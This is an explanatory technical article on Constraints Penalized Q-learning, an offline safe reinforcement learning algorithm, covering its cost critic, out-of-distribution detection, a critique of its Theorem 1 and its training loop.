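# Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) for offline safe reinforcement learning

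## The problem: learning a safe policy from fixed data

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) is an algorithm for offline safe reinforcement learning. It learns from a fixed dataset, with no new trials, how a machine should act to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost under a set limit. Haoran Xu, Xianyuan Zhan and Xiangyu Zhu, of Xidian University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese company JD, released it as a preprint in July 2021. It was a spotlight paper at Reinforcement Learning for Real Life, a workshop at the ICML 2021 conference, and the final version appeared at the AAAI conference as *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The official code is on GitHub under the account ryanxhr. Much later work on the problem starts from CPQ. For example, *CDCP* (2026), a paper on diffusion models for offline safe learning,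 begins its history of the field with CPQ.

### Reward, cost and the limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an action $a$ (the torque on each motor) and receives a reward $r$ (say, for distance covered). A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost $c$ to every step. In the CPQ paper's tests, the cost is the torque, because high torque wears motors out.

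Two totals then describe a policy, its expected cumulative reward and its expected cumulative cost:

$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. The goal is to maximize $R(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi)\le l$, where $l$ is the cost limit. Notation varies slightly between papers; *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024), for example, writes the limit as $\kappa$ and sums an episode's costs without discounting.

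The constraint applies to the average cost over episodes. With a limit of 30, a policy that has a cost of 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth complies, because its average is 29. Averaging makes sense for motor wear, which accumulates across episodes, but not for a car that hits someone in the tenth. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li et al., 2024) calls this a soft constraint and considers it unacceptable in safety-critical industrial use. Zhan, one of CPQ's three authors, also co-wrote that paper. The alternative is a hard constraint, which forbids any violation at any step. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) defines it as a cumulative cost of exactly zero.

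Zheng and colleagues point out that setting $l=0$ in the soft version to enforce a hard constraint works badly in practice. Costs are never negative, so a learned estimate with any error will hardly ever be exactly zero, and almost no policy qualifies. Their method instead checks whether some policy could avoid every future violation from a given state. CPQ addresses only the soft problem, and the CPQ paper lists hard constraints as future work.

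### How a fixed dataset misleads the learner

To choose well, the agent needs an estimate of where each action leads. CPQ trains neural networks called critics for this. The reward critic $Q_r(s,a)$ estimates the future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on, and the cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$ does the same for cost. The dataset holds only single transitions: a state, an action, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state $s'$. Training builds long-run totals out of these by repeating the Bellman backup, which sets a critic's value to the immediate reward or cost plus the discounted value of what follows. For cost:

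$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

The next state $s'$ comes from the dataset, but the next action $a'$ comes from the policy being trained. That policy may differ considerably from the behavior policy $\pi_\beta$, the policy or mixture of policies that produced the data. If $\pi_\beta$ would rarely or never take $a'$ in $s'$, the action is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the critic has little or no data for estimating its value.

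A critic's errors on actions missing from the data do not cancel out, because a policy that seeks high values picks the overestimated actions and avoids the underestimated ones. As an invented example, suppose the data contain two actions for some state, with reward values of 50 and 60. A third action, absent from the data, has a true value of 20, but the reward critic outputs 90. The policy will pick the third action, and the backup will carry $0.99\times 90$ into the value of the previous state. If the critic had output 5 instead, the policy would have avoided the action. For cost, the harmful errors are underestimates. If the known actions cost 25 and 40, and the third has a true cost of 80 but the cost critic outputs 5, then under a limit of 30 the worst of the three actions looks like both the most rewarding and the safest.

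An agent that could still act would try the third action, receive 20 and lower its estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), identifies the loss of this correction as the main obstacle to running ordinary algorithms on fixed data. It also notes that during training only the actions can be unfamiliar, because every state the backup uses comes from the dataset. Unfamiliar states become a problem once the policy is deployed and drifts away from the situations in the data.

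The errors compound over repeated backups. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, show that the total error after each round is at most that round's new error plus $\gamma$ times the largest expected error carried over from the next state. A steady error of $\delta$ per round can therefore grow to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, a hundredfold increase when $\gamma=0.99$. They also trained soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, on expert data for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The real returns were negative while the critic's values became enormous, and more data did not close the gap. On data from a purely random policy, where every action is equally familiar, an ordinary algorithm often did well. Together, these results are decent evidence that the failure comes from unfamiliar actions rather than the size of the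 dataset.

### Two constraints at once

Offline reinforcement learning has a usual remedy for this, which is to hold the policy close to the behavior policy so that the backup seldom needs the value of a strange action. Safe reinforcement learning has a usual remedy for cost, which is to constrain it. Combining the two gives the approach that Xu and colleagues call naive:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]\le l,\qquad D(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\epsilon.$$

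Here $D$ measures how far the policy's action probabilities lie from those of the behavior policy, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The Lagrangian method turns the constraints into penalties, so that the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_r]-\lambda_1\big(\mathbb{E}[Q_c]-l\big)-\lambda_2\big(D(\pi,\pi_\beta)-\epsilon\big).$$

Each weight $\lambda$ rises while its constraint is broken and falls once the policy meets it.

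The "naive" formulation is still the standard statement of the problem. Zheng and colleagues give the same two-constraint formula before moving on to state-by-state safety, as does *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty, with safety, reward and closeness to the data as competing objectives.

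Xu and colleagues object to how this approach works on mixed data. As an invented example, suppose the cost limit is 30 per episode. Half the episodes come from a careful policy with a cost of 20 and a reward of 1,000, and half from a reckless one with a cost of 60 and a reward of 3,000.

| What the learned policy does | Cost | Reward | Within the limit of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the data, half careful and half reckless | 40 | 2,000 | No |
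| Leans to the careful side, 60 to 40 | 36 | 1,800 | No |
| Leans further, 75 to 25 | 30 | 1,500 | Just |
| Copies the careful episodes only | 20 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Adds only the cheap gains of the reckless episodes to careful behavior | 28 | 2,500 | Yes |

A policy that imitates the data has the same average cost, which exceeds the limit. To meet the limit of 30, it has to move a quarter of its probability from reckless to careful behavior. If the closeness constraint allows less change than that, no policy satisfies both constraints, and the Lagrangian method cannot converge. The cost weight pushes the policy toward the careful half of the data, while the closeness weight pulls it back to the mixture. Both weights keep growing, so the reward term counts for less and less. Xu and colleagues report a similar back-and-forth in one of their baselines.

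Discarding the reckless half before training removes the conflict, since the policy can then stay close to safe data, but it also loses most of the reward. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that 1,500 of the 2,000 extra points in a reckless episode come from stretches where speed adds only 8 to the cost. A policy that is fast on those stretches and careful elsewhere outperforms everything else in the table and stays under the limit, but no episode in the data looks like it. To learn this policy, an algorithm has to stitch together transitions from both halves.

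Yao and colleagues later identified the same problem and called it the safe dataset mismatch. In their terms, a dataset is tempting if the policy behind it earns more reward than the best safe policy could, so staying close to it breaks the cost limit. It is conservative if that policy has both lower reward and lower cost than the best safe policy, so staying close to it wastes reward. Their theorem bounds the gap in cost between the learned policy and the best safe one by a multiple of the distance between the data and the best safe policy's behavior. This upper bound allows a large gap but doesn't prove that one occurs, so the arithmetic of the example is the better argument. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) adds, more generally, that staying close to a dataset doesn't guarantee safety if the dataset still contains unsafe states.

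### How far the objection reaches

The arithmetic depends on what $D$ measures. In the table, a policy is close to the data if it takes each action about as often as it appears in the data. Kumar and colleagues called that requirement "overly restrictive" in 2019, and their algorithm BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) aims for a looser one, called a support constraint as opposed to a distribution constraint. The policy must give zero probability to actions that the behavior policy takes with probability below a threshold, but it can divide its probability among the other actions in any way. Careful and reckless actions are both common in the example, so a support constraint permits every row of the table, including the last, and the conflict with the cost limit disappears.

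The distinction between distribution and support constraints also matters outside safety. Levine and colleagues reproduce a small example in which the agent must walk along a line to a goal, using data from a policy that strongly prefers to step the other way. A distribution constraint keeps the agent from finding the best route, but a support constraint does not. In *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trace the failure to data in which behavior varies more in some states than in others. For example, drivers nearly all behave alike at a red light but very differently when they merge onto a highway, and a distribution constraint applies the same strength to both situations. In their maze test, two distribution-constrained methods stayed too close to the aimless behavior recorded in the wide rooms, and when the constraints were loosened, the agent hit the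 walls of the narrow corridors. With an approximate support constraint, it reached the goal 80% of the time. They expect distribution constraints to do reasonably well where behavior varies evenly across states. A mixture of careful and reckless episodes is probably uneven, since the two policies may act alike on quiet stretches and differ where going fast is unsafe.

The abstract of the CPQ paper therefore overstates the problem by claiming that combining techniques from safe and offline learning can only yield sub-optimal solutions. The example proves this only for methods that tightly match action frequencies. BEAR uses a support constraint instead, so the argument against it has to rest on how it behaves in practice, where the argument is stronger than the definition of a support constraint would suggest.

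BEAR cannot compute the support of an unknown behavior policy, so it uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that it estimates from a few sampled actions. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as only roughly suited to the purpose, and concede that constraining actions can be too conservative when the data come from a mixture of policies. In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) ran BEAR with its recommended threshold and saw the closeness weight rise throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never met the constraint. BEAR's constraint is permissive in theory, but here it acted as a heavy penalty for leaving the data. With a cost weight added, this would look much like the seesaw above, though that is an inference and the CPQ paper does not isolate the cause.

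Wu and colleagues also found no clear benefit from support matching over distribution matching. This is weaker evidence here because their datasets came from one partially trained policy with varying amounts of noise, not from two policies that behave in opposite ways. *BRAC+* (2021) reports the opposite problem on data closer to the mixed case. On two tasks whose data combine a mediocre policy with an expert one, the MMD penalty on OOD actions was too small, and the learned policies did no better than plain imitation.

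A support constraint is thus only as good as the estimate of what the data cover, as *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges for its own method. Mixed data make this estimate harder. Levine and colleagues warn that a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters of actions can peak in the gap between them, where there are no data. CPQ also needs an estimate of coverage, but it drops the closeness constraint from the policy's objective and uses the estimate to raise the cost of unfamiliar actions, so the policy has only one constraint to satisfy.

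## The cost critic: marking unfamiliar actions as unsafe

CPQ trains its cost critic to estimate the long-run cost of actions that the data cover, and to output values above the limit $l$ for actions that the data do not cover, whatever their true cost. A single comparison with the limit can then exclude both unfamiliar actions and those that the data show to be too costly. This requires a way to recognize unfamiliar actions and a way to raise their estimated costs without disturbing the estimates for familiar ones.

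### Detecting unfamiliar actions

Before they train the policy, Xu and colleagues fit a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) to the dataset. A CVAE consists of two networks. The encoder takes a state and an action and outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a bell curve over a hidden code $z$. The decoder takes the state and a code drawn from that curve, and tries to reproduce the action. Training maximizes

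$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|s,a)}\big[\log p(a|s,z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z|s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big],$$

where $q$ is the encoder's bell curve and $p$ the decoder's distribution over actions. The first term is higher when the decoder reproduces the action accurately. The second is a penalty on codes that stray from the standard bell curve $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The weight $\beta$ is 1 in an ordinary variational autoencoder and 1.5 in CPQ.

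The penalty holds the codes of recorded actions near $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. Nothing in training does the same for actions that never appeared, so their codes can land far away, and CPQ uses this distance as its measure of unfamiliarity. At each training step it takes a batch of states from the data, samples $n=10$ actions per state from the current policy, and passes each through the encoder. It flags every action whose KL divergence is at least a threshold $d$. For a one-dimensional code the divergence is

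$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big).$$

Suppose $d=1$. If the encoder maps an action to $\mu=0.3$ and $\sigma=0.9$, the divergence is 0.06 and the action passes. If it maps an action to $\mu=2.5$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the divergence is 3.4 and CPQ flags the action. When the code has several dimensions, their divergences add up.

CPQ draws the candidates from the policy, so it doesn't need a model of every action missing from the data, which would be hard to build when actions are continuous. A wrong cost estimate does harm only if the policy is likely to choose the action, and if the policy shifts to another unfamiliar action, later samples can include that one too. BEAR, the support-constrained algorithm, also fits a CVAE to the data, but uses it to generate actions for its distance measure.

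### Where the detector goes wrong

Outside reinforcement learning, *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses the same score, the divergence between an encoder's output and $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, to detect unusual inputs to software-controlled machines. However, the score has weaknesses as a measure of familiarity because of how the autoencoder learns.

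The training objective approximates how probable an action is under the data by combining a reconstruction term with a divergence term. The detector uses only the divergence, so an action can look familiar even though the decoder cannot reproduce it. Suppose the careful policy applies a torque of 0.2 in some state, the reckless policy applies 0.8, and the data contain nothing in between. To tell the two actions apart, the encoder might place their codes on either side of zero, at $\mu=-0.8$ and $\mu=0.8$, both with $\sigma=0.6$. Each then has a divergence of 0.51. A smooth encoder may well place a torque of 0.5 halfway between them, at $\mu=0$. With the same $\sigma$, its divergence is 0.19, so the action absent from the data is scored as the most familiar of the three. No choice of $d$ can flag it and pass the other two. Such gaps are most likely in mixed datasets, the kind CPQ is meant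 for.

Adding the reconstruction term back might expose some of these actions, but it would not reliably fix the problem. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) cites a well-known failure with images. A variational autoencoder trained on photographs of common objects (CIFAR10) fails to identify most pictures of house-number digits (SVHN) as unfamiliar, because its likelihood scores for the two sets overlap. The encoder is also a neural network, so, like a critic, it can only extrapolate when given an action unlike anything in its training data.

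The detector also flags some actions that are in the data. Xu and colleagues set the threshold $d$ from the divergences of the dataset's own state-action pairs. They tried the 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles, and the 75th worked best. At that setting, a quarter of the recorded pairs score above $d$ and are falsely flagged as unfamiliar. Lowering $d$ produces more false alarms, while raising it lets more unfamiliar actions through.

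In experiments by Xu and colleagues, CPQ's costs sometimes ended up below the limit. They attribute this to false alarms, in which the detector flagged actions that were in the data as unfamiliar and made the cost estimates for those actions "erroneously large". They infer the false alarms from the low costs and give no error rate for the detector. They propose using a better detector, such as one based on energy scores, which are another way to measure how unusual an input is.

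Failing to flag an unfamiliar action can leave a dangerous action with a low cost estimate, while a false alarm removes a usable action from the policy's choices. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes both outcomes as common in the field, and notes that policies that handle unfamiliar states and actions badly may violate the constraints or become overly conservative once deployed.

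### Raising the cost of flagged actions

CPQ trains the cost critic by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-\mathcal{T}^\pi Q_c(s,a)\big)^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the dataset, $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q_c$ is the target from the Bellman backup, and $\nu$ is the distribution of flagged actions. The squared term is standard and keeps the estimated cost of each recorded action close to its target. The second term has a minus sign, so minimizing the whole expression raises the estimated cost of flagged actions, and the weight $\alpha\ge 0$ controls how strongly. If several of the ten sampled actions exceed the threshold, CPQ averages their estimated costs. If none does, the second term is zero and only the standard update remains.

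A fixed $\alpha$ is awkward to choose. If it is too small, flagged actions stay under the limit. If an action never appears in the data, no squared term holds its value down, and in a critic that stores a separate value for every state and action, any positive $\alpha$ would push that value up forever. Xu and colleagues therefore adjust $\alpha$ during training:

$$\min_{Q_c}\max_{\alpha\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(Q_c-\mathcal{T}^\pi Q_c\big)^2\Big]-\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]-l_c\Big).$$

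This uses the Lagrangian method again, but constrains the critic instead of the policy. While the average estimated cost of flagged actions is below the target $l_c$, $\alpha$ rises, which strengthens the upward push on those estimates. Once the average exceeds $l_c$, $\alpha$ falls. The target has to be above the limit $l$. Xu and colleagues use $l_c=1.5\,l$ in every task, so a limit of 30 gives a target of 45.

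The margin matters because the rule controls only an average. Two flagged actions with estimated costs of 20 and 70 meet the target of 45 exactly, but the first would still count as safe under a limit of 30. A larger $l_c$ makes this less likely but distorts the critic more.

Like many algorithms, CPQ trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate, to counter the tendency of learned values to run too high. It trains only one cost critic, because the lower of two cost estimates would be the optimistic one.

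### Why CPQ does not simply reverse CQL

The idea of building caution into a critic comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an algorithm for offline learning without a cost limit. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) add two terms to the usual loss for the reward critic. One lowers the values of actions that the policy favors, and the other raises the values of actions in the dataset. They prove that the policy's estimated value does not exceed its true value if these terms have a large enough weight. The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) presents CPQ as an extension of CQL to safe learning, with high costs in place of low rewards.

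CPQ checks each of the policy's actions and raises the cost only of those the detector flags as unfamiliar. The obvious extension would be to flip the signs, raising the cost of all the policy's actions and lowering the cost of the dataset's. Xu and colleagues reject this because raising the cost of familiar actions hurts performance.

The CPQ paper does not explain why the same side effect is tolerable for reward, but the reason is probably that a policy that maximizes reward needs only the ranking of actions. If two actions have reward values of 50 and 60 and CQL lowers both by 15, the second is still better. A cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms, because CPQ compares it with a fixed limit. If two actions cost 22 and 28 and a flipped CQL raises both estimates by 10, both are rejected under a limit of 30, even though their true costs are below it.

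CQL's second term reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In a table of values, the combined adjustment to an action is proportional to $\pi(a|s)/\pi_\beta(a|s)-1$, which is zero when the policy takes the action as often as it appears in the data. Suppose a good, safe action makes up 20% of the data in some state and the policy learns to take it 80% of the time. The adjustment is then $0.8/0.2-1=3$ times the weight, even though the action is familiar. A flipped CQL would thus penalize the policy for concentrating on the best recorded actions. Closely matching the data's action frequencies is unsuitable for mixed datasets for the same reason. A detector that works as intended avoids this fault because it depends on whether the data cover an action, not on how much more often the policy takes it.

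### Theorem 1 and its proof

Xu and colleagues support the cost loss with a theorem for an idealized critic that stores a separate value for every state and action. They call an action out-of-distribution if $\pi_\beta(a|s)/\nu(a|s)\le\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the flagged distribution $\nu$ must produce the action at least ten times as often as the behavior policy $\pi_\beta$.

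Setting the derivative of the cost loss to zero gives the value after each round of training:

$$\hat Q_c^{k+1}(s,a)=\mathcal{T}^\pi\hat Q_c^{k}(s,a)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\nu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}.$$

Each round thus adds a surcharge to the ordinary backup. The surcharge is large for actions that $\nu$ produces often and the data rarely contain. For a common action that the detector flags by mistake, the ratio is smaller and so is the damage. Repeating the update until the values settle gives the first part of Theorem 1:

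$$\hat Q_c^\pi=Q_c^\pi+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\,\frac{\nu}{\pi_\beta}.$$

In this formula $Q_c^\pi$ is the true cost, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P^\pi$ is the matrix of probabilities that one state-action pair follows another under the policy. The second part of the theorem states that the estimated cost of every out-of-distribution action reaches at least $l$ if

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \max\Big\{2\epsilon\max_{s,a}\big(l-Q_c^\pi(s,a)\big)\big(I-\gamma P^\pi\big)(s,a),\ 0\Big\}.$$

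The first part is correct, but the proof of the second contains an error. To isolate $\alpha$, Xu and colleagues multiply both sides of an inequality by $I-\gamma P^\pi$, and justify the step by describing this matrix as having only non-negative entries. It generally does not. If two state-action pairs always lead to each other and $\gamma=0.9$, then

$$I-\gamma P^\pi=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}5.3&4.7\\4.7&5.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

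Only the inverse is non-negative in general. Multiplying an inequality by a matrix with negative entries can break it.

The error can affect the result. The stated bound multiplies a number by a matrix, so its meaning is unclear. If the matrix is read as one of its diagonal entries, the bound happens to be sufficient. But the proof applies the matrix to the whole list of shortfalls $l-Q_c^\pi$, and the resulting bound can be too small. For example, let $l=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and suppose a flagged action costs 4 immediately and leads only to unflagged actions that cost nothing. For each pair, applying the matrix to the shortfalls gives $(1-\gamma)l-c$, which is $-3$ for the flagged action and 1 for the others. The largest value is 1, so the bound is $\alpha\ge0.2$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\nu/\pi_\beta$ exactly 10, the surcharge is $0.1\times10=1$, and the flagged action's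 estimated cost is 5, only half the limit.

A short repair, which is not in the CPQ paper, gives a bound that always works. The inverse equals the series

$$(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}=I+\gamma P^\pi+\gamma^2(P^\pi)^2+\cdots,$$

and no term has a negative entry, so the inverse is at least as large as $I$ in every entry. The total increase for an out-of-distribution action is therefore at least its own surcharge, which is at least $\alpha/(2\epsilon)$. For this to cover the shortfall, it is enough that

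$$\alpha\ \ge\ 2\epsilon\,\max_{s\in\mathcal{B},\,a\in A_\epsilon}\,\max\big(l-Q_c^\pi(s,a),\,0\big),$$

where $A_\epsilon$ is the set of out-of-distribution actions, the only ones whose estimates have to reach the limit. In the example the flagged action falls short by 6, so the bound is $2\times0.1\times6=1.2$. The surcharge is then 6, which brings the estimate from 4 to exactly 10, and any slightly larger $\alpha$ puts it over the limit. Since true costs are never negative, $\alpha\ge2\epsilon l$ also suffices, and it has the advantage that nobody needs to know the true costs to compute it.

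The theorem's assumptions limit it more than the faulty step does. It requires every action in $\nu$ to have some probability under $\pi_\beta$, because otherwise the surcharge divides by zero. Xu and colleagues define $\pi_\beta$ by counting actions in the dataset. With continuous actions, such as motor torques, a sampled action will almost never match a recorded one exactly, so the theorem, taken literally, covers almost none of the actions that CPQ flags in practice. Kumar and colleagues make a similar assumption in the CQL analysis, which they say is for simplicity. For an action with no data at all, the loss still pushes the cost estimate up, as intended, since nothing opposes the increase. How far a neural network's estimate rises depends on how the network generalizes and how $\alpha$ is tuned, neither of which the theorem addresses.

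Theorem 1 also leaves out sampling error. The corresponding CQL theorem includes a term for it that shrinks with the square root of the number of times a state-action pair appears in the data. The missing term would be largest for out-of-distribution actions, because they are rare by definition. The theorem also defines unfamiliar actions by the ratio $\pi_\beta/\nu$, while the algorithm flags them by KL divergence. Xu and colleagues treat $d$ as a way to adjust $\epsilon$, but they do not prove that any particular $d$ guarantees a particular $\epsilon$.

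### How inflated costs reach familiar actions

Xu and colleagues' own formula implies that the loss also overestimates the costs of some familiar actions, although they expect a suitable $\alpha$ to limit the overestimation to unfamiliar ones. In the series above, $I$ stands for the amount added to an action's own cost, $\gamma P^\pi$ adds the discounted amounts for the actions that may come next, and the later terms add those for actions further ahead. Inflated costs therefore spread back to earlier actions, including those the detector correctly classified as familiar.

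Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the limit $l$ is 10, so that the target $l_c$ is 15. A familiar action has a true cost of 9, which is within the limit. In the state it leads to, the policy has a 0.2 chance of taking a flagged action whose estimated cost has risen to 15, which is 10 above its true cost of 5. The backup adds $0.9\times0.2\times10=1.8$ to the familiar action's cost, raising its estimate to 10.8, which is over the limit. If another action always leads to the familiar one, its estimate also rises, by $0.9\times1.8=1.62$.

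This inflation can fade as training proceeds. The backup uses the current policy's actions, so the extra cost disappears if the policy learns to avoid the flagged action. In the example, the familiar action counts as safe again once the probability of the flagged action falls below about 0.11. Some caution until then is reasonable, because the policy may still take an unfamiliar action whose cost is unknown. But CPQ's policy is a bell curve over actions and may keep some probability on flagged actions close to a good one, so some inflation can remain. A safe action flagged by mistake also inflates the estimated cost of the actions that precede it.

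The low costs in the CPQ experiments could come from backward spread as well as from the false alarms that Xu and colleagues mention. The experiments don't separate the two effects. The difference matters for improving the algorithm, because a perfect detector would eliminate the false alarms but not the spread, as long as the policy gave flagged actions any probability.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) describes a later method that raises the estimated cost of unsafe actions as well as unfamiliar ones. It accepts overestimates because the policy will avoid high-cost actions and so become safer. That is a good reason to overestimate the cost of the flagged action itself, but not that of a familiar action that is within the limit and whose estimated cost is high only because of what might follow it.

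Xu and colleagues describe another way that high costs for unfamiliar actions spread to recorded ones, through the neural network rather than the backup. The network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so cost estimates also rise for recorded actions near the edge of the data. They call the resulting cost critic "distorted", and CPQ uses it only for a pass-or-fail check that filters what the reward critic and the policy learn from.

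## The reward critic and the policy: learning only from actions judged safe

With a cost critic in place, the usual next step would be the Lagrangian update, in which the policy maximizes $Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)$. Xu and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that it did not work well with the inflated cost critic. They give no figures and no diagnosis, but an invented example suggests what may go wrong. Take a limit of $l=10$ and a state in which the policy chooses among three actions:

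| Action | Probability | Reward value | Estimated cost | Within the limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 | 50 | 6 | Yes |
| Fast | 0.3 | 90 | 14 | No |
| Unfamiliar | 0.2 | 120 | 15 (inflated) | No |

Suppose the unfamiliar action's true cost is 5. The policy's true average cost is then 8.2, which is within the limit, but the estimated average is 10.2, so $\lambda$ rises and increases the penalty on familiar actions as well. In the Lagrangian method, a large enough reward estimate can also outweigh the cost penalty. With $\lambda=5$, the steady and fast actions both score 20 and the unfamiliar one scores 45, so the policy moves toward the action with the least reliable reward estimate. The steady action scores higher than the unfamiliar one only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 7.8.

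Raising the cost estimates does not itself change the reward critic. CPQ therefore trains the policy to maximize reward alone, and uses the cost critic only to determine which actions are safe enough to learn from.

### The penalized Bellman operator

For each transition in the dataset, CPQ trains the reward critic toward the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\Big[Q_r(s',a')\cdot\mathbb{1}\big(Q_c(s',a')\le l\big)\Big],$$

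where $\mathbb{E}_{a'}$ is the average over the actions $a'$ that the policy may take in the next state $s'$.

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so a next action contributes its reward value if its estimated cost is within the limit, and zero if not. Xu and colleagues call the resulting update the constraints penalized Bellman operator.

Suppose a transition with reward $r=1$ leads to the state in the table, and $\gamma=0.9$. The ordinary backup gives

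$$1+0.9\,(0.5\times50+0.3\times90+0.2\times120)=69.4,$$

while CPQ's gives $1+0.9\,(0.5\times50)=23.5$. If the policy later learns to take the steady action every time, the target rises to $1+0.9\times50=46$.

The policy's objective contains the same filter:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(Q_c(s,a)\le l\big)\,Q_r(s,a)\Big].$$

In the example, this objective is 25 at the current probabilities and 50 for a policy that always takes the steady action. The other two actions add nothing to it, however high their reward values.

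The backup needs to ignore unsafe actions even when the policy already avoids them. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) show why with a small decision tree in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, a method for automated lane changes. The highest return in the tree is 3, but the path to it runs through an unsafe state. An agent that learns ordinary values and rules out unsafe actions only when it acts will head for the 3, be blocked from the unsafe state, and end with 1. If the backup also ignores unsafe actions, the value of that branch drops to 1 before the agent commits to it, so the agent takes another branch worth 2.

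Kalweit and colleagues exclude unsafe actions from the maximum, whereas CPQ keeps them in the average with a value of zero. In the three-action example, their rule would give 46 immediately, whatever the policy's current probabilities. But it needs a maximum over the safe actions, which is easy to compute for a handful of lane-change decisions and hard for continuous motor torques.

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) uses an operator closer to CPQ's, for offline learning without a cost limit. It applies the same zero-valued filter in both the backup and the policy step, but the filter tests whether the data cover a state-action pair well enough instead of testing the pair's cost. The paper shows that a blocked action then behaves like a move into a state where the agent stays forever and earns no reward.

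That reading explains a side effect of CPQ's filter. Suppose a policy earns 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, so its true value is 100. If the policy puts 10% of its probability on blocked actions in every state, the operator treats each step as having a 10% chance of a dead end, and the value drops to $1/(1-0.99\times0.9)\approx9.2$. Rewards more than a few dozen steps away hardly count. A bell-curve policy centered near the edge of the permitted actions could easily put that much probability on blocked ones, and false alarms by the detector make this more likely.

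Liu and colleagues also argue that checking only how common an action is in its state is too weak a test. If a state appears once in the data, the one recorded action looks typical there, but its estimated value rests on a single observation. On a simulated hopping robot, they compared an offline algorithm called BCQ, which avoids unlikely actions, with a version that also ignored the values of the rarest 2% of states. BCQ's performance rose and then collapsed, while the version with the state filter did not collapse. CPQ probably has the same weakness. Its autoencoder models the probability of an action given the state, and Xu and colleagues say they need not consider unfamiliar states because every training state comes from the dataset.

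### The training loop

CPQ first trains the autoencoder on the recorded state-action pairs and then leaves it fixed. After that it trains two reward critics, one cost critic and the policy together. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of each critic, called a target network, which supplies the next-state values in the backups so that the critics are not chasing their own latest outputs. In each training step, CPQ does the following:

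1. It draws a batch of 256 transitions from the dataset.
2. It samples actions from the policy in each of the batch's states and averages the estimated costs of those the detector flags.
3. It updates the cost critic, which fits the recorded costs and pushes the flagged average up.
4. It updates both reward critics toward the filtered target, using the lower of their two target networks' values for the next action.
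5. It updates the policy on the filtered objective.
6. It moves each target network 0.5% of the way toward its current critic.

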